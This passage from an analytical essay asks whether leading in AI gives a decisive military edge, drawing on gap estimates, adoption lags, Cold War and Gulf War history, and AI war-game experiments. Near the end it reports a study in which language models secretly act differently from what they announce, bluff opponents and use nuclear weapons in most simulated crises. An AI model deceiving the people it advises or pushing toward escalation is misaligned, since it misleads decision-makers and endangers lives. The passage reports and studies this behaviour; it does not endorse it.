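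tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. If most of China's recent progress came from American sources, the gap could widen when those sources dried up. It could also stay small if American progress slowed, because then the Chinese developers would have time to catch up on their own.

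Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models without asking permission. Moonshot planned such a release for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. Open-weight models may matter more than distillation to a small country's army, because the army can skip the training and start with a model close to the frontier.

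### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China's models four to nine months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. By August, American experts estimated the gap at six months or less, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). After the subsequent crackdown on distillation, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

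The same experts, however, thought China was probably years behind in making the advanced chips that AI needs. This gap supports the believers more than any comparison of models does, because a country that can't make enough chips may be unable to match a research effort run by AI.

On other measures, the two countries look almost level. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), in Caixin Global, reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3%. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two models' answers they prefer. Two models may therefore score about the same even if only one of them can break into a computer network.

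Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on Arena, where the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while costing 40% less. But an army has more reason to care about cyber capabilities, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

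Measuring a lead in months can also mislead. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on an index that combines many tests, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on the same index, which Epoch AI equates to four months. The comparison is rough because the newer figure covers open-weight models from every country, but the gap in points has barely changed, while the gap in months is well below the earlier average of seven. The gap in months may have shrunk because the leaders are improving faster, even if the followers have not caught up at all.

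Most estimates also measure the lead backwards, by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A general would want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually report the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast. The two are equal when both sides improve at the same steady pace. In the example where only the American laboratory doubled its pace, the Chinese laboratory would be nine months behind after a year by the backward-looking measure, but would need 18 months to reach the position the American one held at that point.

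All these comparisons cover only models that people outside the companies can test. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between laboratories may be larger than the published one.

### From the laboratory to the field

A new model reaches soldiers and spies only after the adoption lag. A country's fielded lead, meaning its lead in what its forces actually use, is therefore:

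fielded lead = lead in models + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag

If a country's models are six months ahead and its rival takes 12 months to put a new model into service, the country has 18 months to put its own into service before it loses its lead.

Ratcliffe said that before he became director, the CIA took up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to complete the security checks, or 33 months in all. With that delay, the country's fielded lead would be 6 + 12 − 33 = −15, so it would be 15 months behind in the field despite having the better models. Cutting the delay to six months would put it 12 months ahead, a gain of 27 months, which is more than four times its lead in models.

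But six months is still a goal, and Ratcliffe applied it only to "most acquisitions". If the agency bought a model in six months but the security checks still took nine, the total would be 15 months and the fielded lead would be only three. He also reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, but that doesn't show how long each one took. The rival's 12 months is an assumption, because nobody outside the Chinese army knows its real adoption lag. The doubts that Chinese officers have published about their data and networks suggest it could be longer.

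The calculation also depends on what counts as adoption. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If integration counted as adoption, the fielded lead in the example would be almost 18 months. But installing a model on a military network doesn't by itself make a headquarters more effective, because its staff still have to learn to use it.

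Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, explained in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why some innovations spread slowly. Adopting one takes money and what he calls organisational capital, an armed force's capacity to change how it works. Old institutions that have a fixed idea of their main job and rarely experiment have less of it. The first mover keeps its advantage for longer when an innovation demands a lot of both, because few rivals can follow. Rivals soon adopt an innovation that is cheap and fits existing units.

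In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that AI would give only a short first-mover advantage if commercial companies led its development, because rivals could easily get similar technology. He expected purely military uses to spread more slowly. Commercial companies did take the lead, and Chinese models have made access even cheaper. Cost is therefore a weak barrier to using AI, though it remains a strong one to training the best models. Reorganising staffs, jobs and chains of command is harder than getting the technology, and a country that invents the best models may be no better at this than its rival.

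The Pentagon's progress so far is mixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit it with removing barriers that should have gone long ago. But the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their status. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that the 30-day deadline for adopting new models could backfire, because users will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has had time to find out how it fails.

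Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, extends the argument beyond the army. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the countries that rose furthest were the ones that spread a general-purpose technology across their whole economy. They often weren't the ones that invented the most. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used new machine tools in industry after industry. If the same holds for AI, having many competent engineers in factories, ministries and supply depots would matter more than having a few brilliant laboratories.

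Ding's theory is about economic power, which builds up over decades. It is a good guide to who could sustain a long war or rivalry, but a weaker guide to who would win a war next year. People also disagree about which country it favours. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues the opposite, that China is most likely to dominate in applications because it already builds factories and infrastructure faster and can override objections about lost jobs. It describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow", which means catching up in chips, staying close in models and winning on applications.

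Believers in rapid progress have a good answer to both Horowitz and Ding. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills, but AGI would already have those skills. It could write the software that connects it to old equipment, or train the staff. This might shorten the adoption lag a great deal, but commanders would still have to decide to trust it, and some people would have to give up jobs or budgets. If progress is accelerating, a slow adopter also loses more with each month of delay.

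### When the supplier refuses

Private companies also own most of the United States' lead in models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of the best of them, Anthropic. The company wanted limits on the military use of its Claude models because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

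The Pentagon then found it hard to do without the company. On 1 May it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, as Kane and Chaudhry report. In mid-July the Air Force gave contractors until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems. Within a month it told them they could disregard the order for now. The NSA, which had been using the company's Mythos model all along, was testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official told reporters that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

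In August a federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule, letting it keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary.

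That fear is serious for any army. An AI company may be able to change a model its customer already relies on, whereas a shell supplier can refuse the next order but can't change the shells already in the depot. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company that knows how its model fails is right to keep it away from some uses. Whoever is right, the Pentagon's lead is only as large as the lead of the best model it can use. If the next-best American model were two months behind the one it had banned, the ban would reduce the Pentagon's lead in fielded AI by two months, plus the time needed to replace and retest everything built on the old model.

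Having eight suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to lose one, but it doesn't help if they all want the same limits or sell the same models to the world on the day the Pentagon gets them. Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaison staff inside the companies and giving the department a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models, during which rivals couldn't distil them. But three months of exclusive access would be of little use to a buyer who needed 33 months, and it would delay the broad civilian use that Ding considers the real source of power.

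### Planning to come second

If leads are this uncertain, a government might do better to prepare for losing one, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their Rideout paper of April 2026. They warn that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They want the country to have a sturdier AI industry and to be able to counter whatever military uses of AI a rival develops, regardless of who gets to AGI first. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they don't propose slowing AI down or offer a plan for winning the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies similar reasoning to the wider economy, where a country's gains from AI have to be weighed against the harm from accidents and misuse.

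Believers reply that a country can't wait for a rival's lead to end if that lead never stops growing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes both this view and the opposite one. Most economists would expect rivals to invest, imitate and eventually erode an early lead in AGI, as they have with other technologies. But AGI might be different if it let the leader permanently limit its rival's ability to compete. Preparing to come second would then amount to preparing to lose. Believers can add that not racing is the worse mistake, because a country that races for a lead that proves temporary only wastes money, while one that fails to race for a permanent lead never gets another chance.

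Frelinger and Mueller think racing could provoke a war, not only waste money. Besides fast progress, the believers' case requires either that the rival can't get the same speed-up a few months later, or that the leader is willing and able to stop the rival in the meantime. China's shortage of chips makes the first condition plausible for some years. The second again raises the risk of nuclear retaliation.

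## What earlier decisive technologies did

From July 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This monopoly lasted several times longer than the usual estimates of the American lead in AI. If a technological lead lets a country dictate terms to its rivals, the United States should have been able to do so in those four years.

### The nuclear monopoly

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but Soviet diplomats conceded nothing to him at a conference in London in September 1945. Over the next four years Stalin tightened control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists won the civil war in China.

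The bomb did bring some gains. Japan surrendered within days of the attack on Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed, since Japan had already lost its navy and the Soviet Union had just entered the war. Fear of the bomb may also have been one reason Stalin chose not to shoot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not provide a decisive advantage, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

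At first, belief in the atomic bomb saved money, because Truman relied on the bomb to make up for a smaller army. But Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* lists the US Air Force of those years among the militaries that prepared for the wrong kind of war. It had concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and neglected skills it needed in Korea, such as supporting troops on the ground.

The monopoly also ended sooner than most American experts expected. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. Soviet scientists tested one that August, using a design that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. Truman then approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and military spending roughly tripled during the Korean War. The biggest increase came after the United States had lost its lead. Its next lead, in hydrogen bombs, lasted between nine months and three years,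 depending on which Soviet test one counts as the first.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellites. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a special estimate written that year, in which the American agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The official estimates then shrank:

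| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

The earlier figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the last comes from the estimate itself, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that last figure was too high. According to another estimate released by the State Department, American analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* states that the United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and was never behind.

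The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production. In a note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, admitted that they would rather have given no numbers. They felt they had to give some because the threat was so serious. They also reasoned that failing to find launch sites didn't prove there were none. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, came closer to the truth about the ICBMs.

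Readers made things worse by comparing what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had chosen in about 1958 to build only a few of their bulky first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

Some Americans benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, usually gave the highest estimates. In September 1961, when the other agencies had lowered their estimates to 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

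Kennedy's administration soon learned that the missile gap didn't exist, but it kept building missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The false estimates can't explain all of this, since Eisenhower had started both programmes and the Soviet Union did later expand its force. It had an estimated 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964, and within a few years it had more than the United States. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

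Analysts estimating China's progress in AI have better evidence than Kent had, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish. But they are nearly as short of evidence as he was when they estimate what the Chinese army has put into service, because outsiders cannot test it.

### A billion dollars for military AI

Fear of a rival also helped to start the Pentagon's first large investment in AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, ran it from 1983 to 1993. In 1982 Japan had announced its Fifth Generation programme to build intelligent computers, and Ronald Reagan was already raising defence spending to challenge the Soviet Union. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, argues that together these made politicians willing to pay for the initiative.

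The plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), suggested that the new computers "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts" and would help American forces hold off larger ones. It put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and promised three demonstrations:

- a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour
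- a "pilot's associate" to advise the pilot of a fighter aircraft
- a battle management system to help naval commanders plan

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA calculated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and would have to perform 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and performed 50 to 100 applications a second.

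DARPA had spent just over $1 billion by the end, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history the agency commissioned and then stopped funding. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes what became of the three demonstrations.

In 1985, DARPA's autonomous vehicle followed a road for a kilometre at about one metre a second, slower than most people walk. It later reached 20 kilometres an hour on a track, but shadows and changes in the light caused it to make errors. Its builders were so busy preparing for the next demonstration that they used whatever would get them through it. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park. DARPA gave up developing the vehicle in 1987, and the Army, its intended customer, had never shown much interest. In 1988, the pilot's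 associate needed three hours to do the calculations for 30 minutes of simulated flight. It later improved but never entered service.

The naval system worked. Its developers installed it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, gave it the same data the staff used and had officers try it. By 1987 it had cut one planning task from 15 hours to 90 minutes. DARPA also paid for DART, a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything the initiative had spent on AI. Even if that is true, DART was a very good logistics tool that fell far short of changing the nature of conflict.

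Salisbury concludes that the initiative promised too much and delivered too little, which is true by its own timetable. But DARPA was right about much of what computers would eventually do. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert race it organised, and today's AI models are far better at reasoning than any expert system. Anyone who decided in 1990 that more computing power would never produce useful machine intelligence was also wrong.

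Japan's programme also disappointed, and Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead in AI grew during those ten years. As with the missile gap, the United States had overestimated its rival. The trouble with demonstrations may recur, because Hegseth's pace-setting projects also have demonstration deadlines.

### Precision weapons and the Gulf War

In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the best-known forecast of a revolution in military affairs. He predicted that accurate long-range weapons, linked to automated systems for finding targets, would make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, with effects approaching those of weapons of mass destruction. Soviet leaders removed him as chief that September. The United States was already paying for such weapons, including a fleet of 59 F-117 stealth aircraft that cost more than $6 billion.

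The war against Iraq in 1991 seemed to prove Ogarkov right. In less than six weeks, 795,000 Coalition troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost 240 people to enemy action, or fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) calculates that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition losses had been three times too high, and some official forecasts were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

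Many people credited technology for the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War, while others attributed it to Iraqi weakness. The political scientist John Mueller found in *The Perfect Enemy* that the Iraqi army was much smaller than the Pentagon maintained and had hardly any strategy or tactics. Stephen Biddle thought neither explanation was enough.

Biddle argued that bombing alone can't explain the attackers' low losses, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign. The crews of at least 600 of them probably fought back, while the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. He also argued that advanced American tanks can't explain the low losses, because the Marines mostly had a model from the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's but inflicted heavier losses on their attackers.

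Biddle argues that new technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, in which nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. Researchers had recreated the battle in a computer simulation, so Biddle could change one factor at a time and rerun it. Removing the advanced American technology raised American losses about tenfold. Biddle also corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to post lookouts, and concluded that a skilled defence would have raised Coalition losses to the prewar forecasts or higher.

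Biddle (1997) answered his critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press had argued that the Coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to win. He pointed out that Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack at Burqan without loss. Biddle replied that defending is much easier than attacking. Press also argued that the newest American tank was nearly invulnerable. Biddle countered that in one battle at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits but knocked out four of these American tanks.

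Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the Coalition won so easily, and Biddle asked why it lost so few people. Biddle explains the low losses better, although he relies on a simulation of one desert battle, and its results depend on the rules its programmers wrote. The new weapons saved many lives, but on both accounts the Coalition would have won with older ones.

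If Biddle is right, a lead in AI would help most against an army that makes many mistakes. China's army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it's hard to judge how many it would make.

American planners used the 1991 Gulf War as their yardstick, and in 2003 a smaller force with more precise weapons took Baghdad in three weeks. Iraqi insurgents then began burying home-made bombs beside roads, as did fighters in Afghanistan. By 2011 the Pentagon had given more than $18 billion to its organisation for countering such bombs. The bombs kept killing soldiers, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

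Believers can fairly object that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001 are weak evidence about a war between regular forces. The United States was trying to remake both societies, which no weapon can do. In a war over Taiwan it would be trying to stop an invasion fleet, which is much closer to what it achieved in 1991, when it drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

### When a technological lead paid off

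The Battle of Midway in 1942 is a better example for believers than the Gulf War. It was fought between major powers, and better information probably decided it. American code-breakers worked out that Japan was about to attack the small Pacific island. The US Navy positioned three aircraft carriers for an ambush and sank four Japanese carriers while losing one. The code-breakers' work is also a good model for what AI might do, since they turned a mass of intercepted signals into a prediction. But the advantage depended on secrecy, because Japan could have ended it by changing its codes in time.

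Radar helped Britain hold off the German air force in 1940. Germany also had good radar, but Britain's advantage was a network of telephone lines and control rooms that turned radar reports into orders for fighter pilots within minutes. Hegseth could cite this to support adopting AI quickly, but it is a poor argument for having the best model.

The most lopsided victories came in colonial wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed around 10,000 people and lost about 50 of its own. Machine guns gave no such advantage in 1914, when European armies on both sides had them and fought to a standstill. Even in colonial wars the gap could close, as when Ethiopia bought modern rifles and cannon and routed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

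### Counting wars

Single battles can support almost any theory, so some researchers have counted wars instead. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), examined about 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but only 45% of those fought after 1950.

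In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments with more mechanised armies were less likely to win, even after allowing for other differences. Lyall and Wilson argue this is because soldiers who live on bases and travel in vehicles learn little about the people around them, so they can't tell who the insurgents are.

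Wars between regular armies are more relevant to the belief about AI. In *Military Power*, Biddle notes that soldiers and diplomats who studied the balance of forces were badly surprised in 1914, 1940, 1973 and 1991. Biddle also compared the age of each side's tanks and aircraft in a small set of wars since the 1950s, and found that newer equipment poorly predicted who would win. Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) offers more support for the belief. Across several hundred twentieth-century battles, armies from richer countries did better relative to their losses, and wealth predicted this better than democracy or education did. But wealth pays for training and maintenance as well as weapons, so Beckley's result doesn't isolate the effect of technology. None of these studies measures what an extra billion spent on new weapons achieves.

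These studies also share the weakness of counting only wars. A country that is hopelessly behind will often give in without fighting, so the studies may leave out some of technology's effect.

### How far the past applies to AI

Biden's memorandum on AI listed radar and other successes. Among sceptics, Greenwood repeats six inventions that Biddle says military thinkers of the day overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Both lists are selective because they were drawn up with hindsight. King (2023), in *AI At War*, observes that military revolutions have often turned out less radical than their advocates first assumed. That is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on few cases.

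There are too few past cases to show precisely how often such technologies prove decisive. Suppose six earlier technologies all failed to give anyone a decisive advantage. If each had a 39% chance of doing so, all six would still fail about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). That record would be hard to reconcile with the view that such technologies are usually decisive, but it couldn't rule out a one-in-three chance for the next one.

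AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that support both sides of the argument. It is general-purpose, so it might improve planning and training, which limited what earlier weapons could do. That would help the country that leads in AI, but it might help a less skilled army even more. For example, an Iraqi brigade that failed to post lookouts might have posted them if it had had a competent AI adviser.

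The American government lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb in four years, even though it kept the work inside its own guarded laboratories. This suggests that a lead in AI will be harder to keep, because private companies build AI and sell it around the world.

AI also changes much faster. A bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city today, but a frontier model is out of date within a year, so a country has to keep paying to stay ahead. However, AI is starting to design its successors, which nuclear bombs couldn't do. If it gets good enough at this, a six-month lead could matter more than the four-year nuclear monopoly did, though we can't judge how likely that is from earlier technologies.

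## What tests, war games and surveys show

Experiments can measure what AI adds to military work, which the history of bombs and missiles can't. AI has done well in most published tests, but these usually cover one narrow task, and few include an opponent with time to learn how the AI behaves.

### Flying

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, AI programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winning program, made by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 instructor in all five fights.

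Both sides flew the same simulated aircraft and could use only guns, so the contest was mostly a test of flying skill. But the program always had its opponent's exact position, while the instructor had to search the sky through a virtual-reality headset. The program won largely by shooting as the two aircraft flew at each other head-on, a tactic American pilots avoid in training because they might collide. The instructor changed tactics for the last fight and survived longer. It is unclear whether a human would have found a weakness in the program over a longer series, such as 50 fights.

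DARPA then had AI programs fly a real aircraft, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The series ended with practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The safety pilots on board never had to take over, but DARPA hasn't revealed who won. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab let an AI program fly one of its Gripen fighters in mock combat at long range, which is closer to how pilots now expect to fight.

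An AI pilot can be useful without beating the best humans. An air force needs years to train a fighter pilot, but it could copy a good program to a thousand existing aircraft in a day. None of these flights tested whether such a fleet would win an air war, which also depends on missiles, radar, fuel and intact runways.

### Planning and targeting

The US Air Force tested AI planners in Las Vegas in 2025, in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In July, six companies and a military team built software to pick the best available weapon for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. It was about as accurate as the crews, despite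 being only two weeks old.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Somebody then has to choose among them, which fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier.

In September the Air Force set participants the harder task of drawing up whole courses of action. They had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft whose base had been damaged and protect a Navy ship drifting without power. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48% of their plans workable. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them produced workable plans 97% of the time.

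Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the organisers deliberately gave the human participants problems outside their training and put them under stress. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% score had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that its software could process it. Ohlund added that none of the companies' tools was ready for use, and that drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

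These figures also compare the best tool's score, 97%, with the human participants' overall score, 48%. That would favour the tools even if tools and people were equally good on average.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look, because staffs do face unfamiliar problems under pressure in war, and an army would willingly tidy its spreadsheets if that doubled the share of workable plans. The lack of an enemy is a more serious limitation. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense describes an opponent who reacted to the plans, and a workable plan can still fail if the enemy has guessed it.

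Better plans may help more than faster ones here, because aircraft can still need hours to arm and reach their target, and a crew that sets out with an unworkable plan can waste those hours.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years practising with the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and identify targets. The Army's best-known result comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). She found that 20 people using Maven could match the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000 people.

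This comparison holds very little constant. The earlier cell had the computers and networks of 2003, and it was working in a real war, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. Better computers and simpler procedures probably account for some of the reduction in staff. Even so, a hundredfold reduction is too large to dismiss, and a headquarters of 20 is much easier to hide than one of 2,000. The corps showed that fewer people could do the same work, but not that it could hit more targets.

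### Language models in a crisis

A general or president might also want AI's advice on when to threaten, fight or stop. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models responded to the same fictional crisis. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president after Chinese militia boats crowded a US carrier group near Taiwan. In the second round, an American AI weapon had misfired and killed some of the Chinese crew, and the teams had to respond to China's reaction. Three OpenAI models played the same two rounds, each simulating a whole team's discussion 80 times.

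The players could choose from 21 actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 matched the experts on only ten and GPT-4o on only nine. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

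Those models are now years out of date, and newer ones may not share their faults. But testing newer models in the same game would still not show whether they give better advice than the experts, because the game had no correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues could measure only how closely a model resembled the experts, and a model that matched them perfectly would be faster but have no better judgement.

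The researchers told some teams of human players that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't. This had no significant effect on the rules the teams recommended for using it. With only about 24 teams in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, officials who think AI wins wars ought to care a good deal about whether a particular AI weapon works.

In a newer study, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models faced opponents who could deceive them and adapt. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Its opponent chose at the same time. Some of the scenarios had a deadline, and this changed who won:

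| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.)

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would act with restraint and did, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

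Claude did best in the games without a deadline but lost four of its six games with one. A defence ministry that had tested the models only without deadlines would therefore have chosen Claude. The number of games is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But the result casts doubt on the idea that one country can have "the best AI" for making decisions, because the model that gave the best advice in one kind of crisis did poorly in another. Claude had good evidence about GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but this misled it because GPT-5.2 behaved differently when time was short. An enemy can similarly make targeting software unreliable by changing its decoys.

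The models also used nuclear weapons in most of their games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. The players had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor gesture to surrender, but no model used any of them, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

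Payne's game always had a winner, even when it ended in nuclear strikes. A real government that won this way might have lost several cities, so the scores are poor evidence of a decisive advantage. They do suggest that if two governments followed such advice, faster decisions would move them toward nuclear war sooner.

More capable models have come out since, and they may play differently. But neither study tested how much a lead in AI helps a side win. An experiment could give one team of officers the newest model and the other team a model from a year earlier, then have the teams play the same war game and swap models for the next one. If whichever team had the newer model kept winning, people who believe AI superiority decides wars would have much better evidence than they have now.

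### Whether officers take the advice

An AI adviser's good advice helps only if officers follow it. Suppose the adviser would correct 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions. Officers who ignore half of those corrections avoid only 10 of the mistakes, and they make some new ones if they also follow the adviser when it is wrong.

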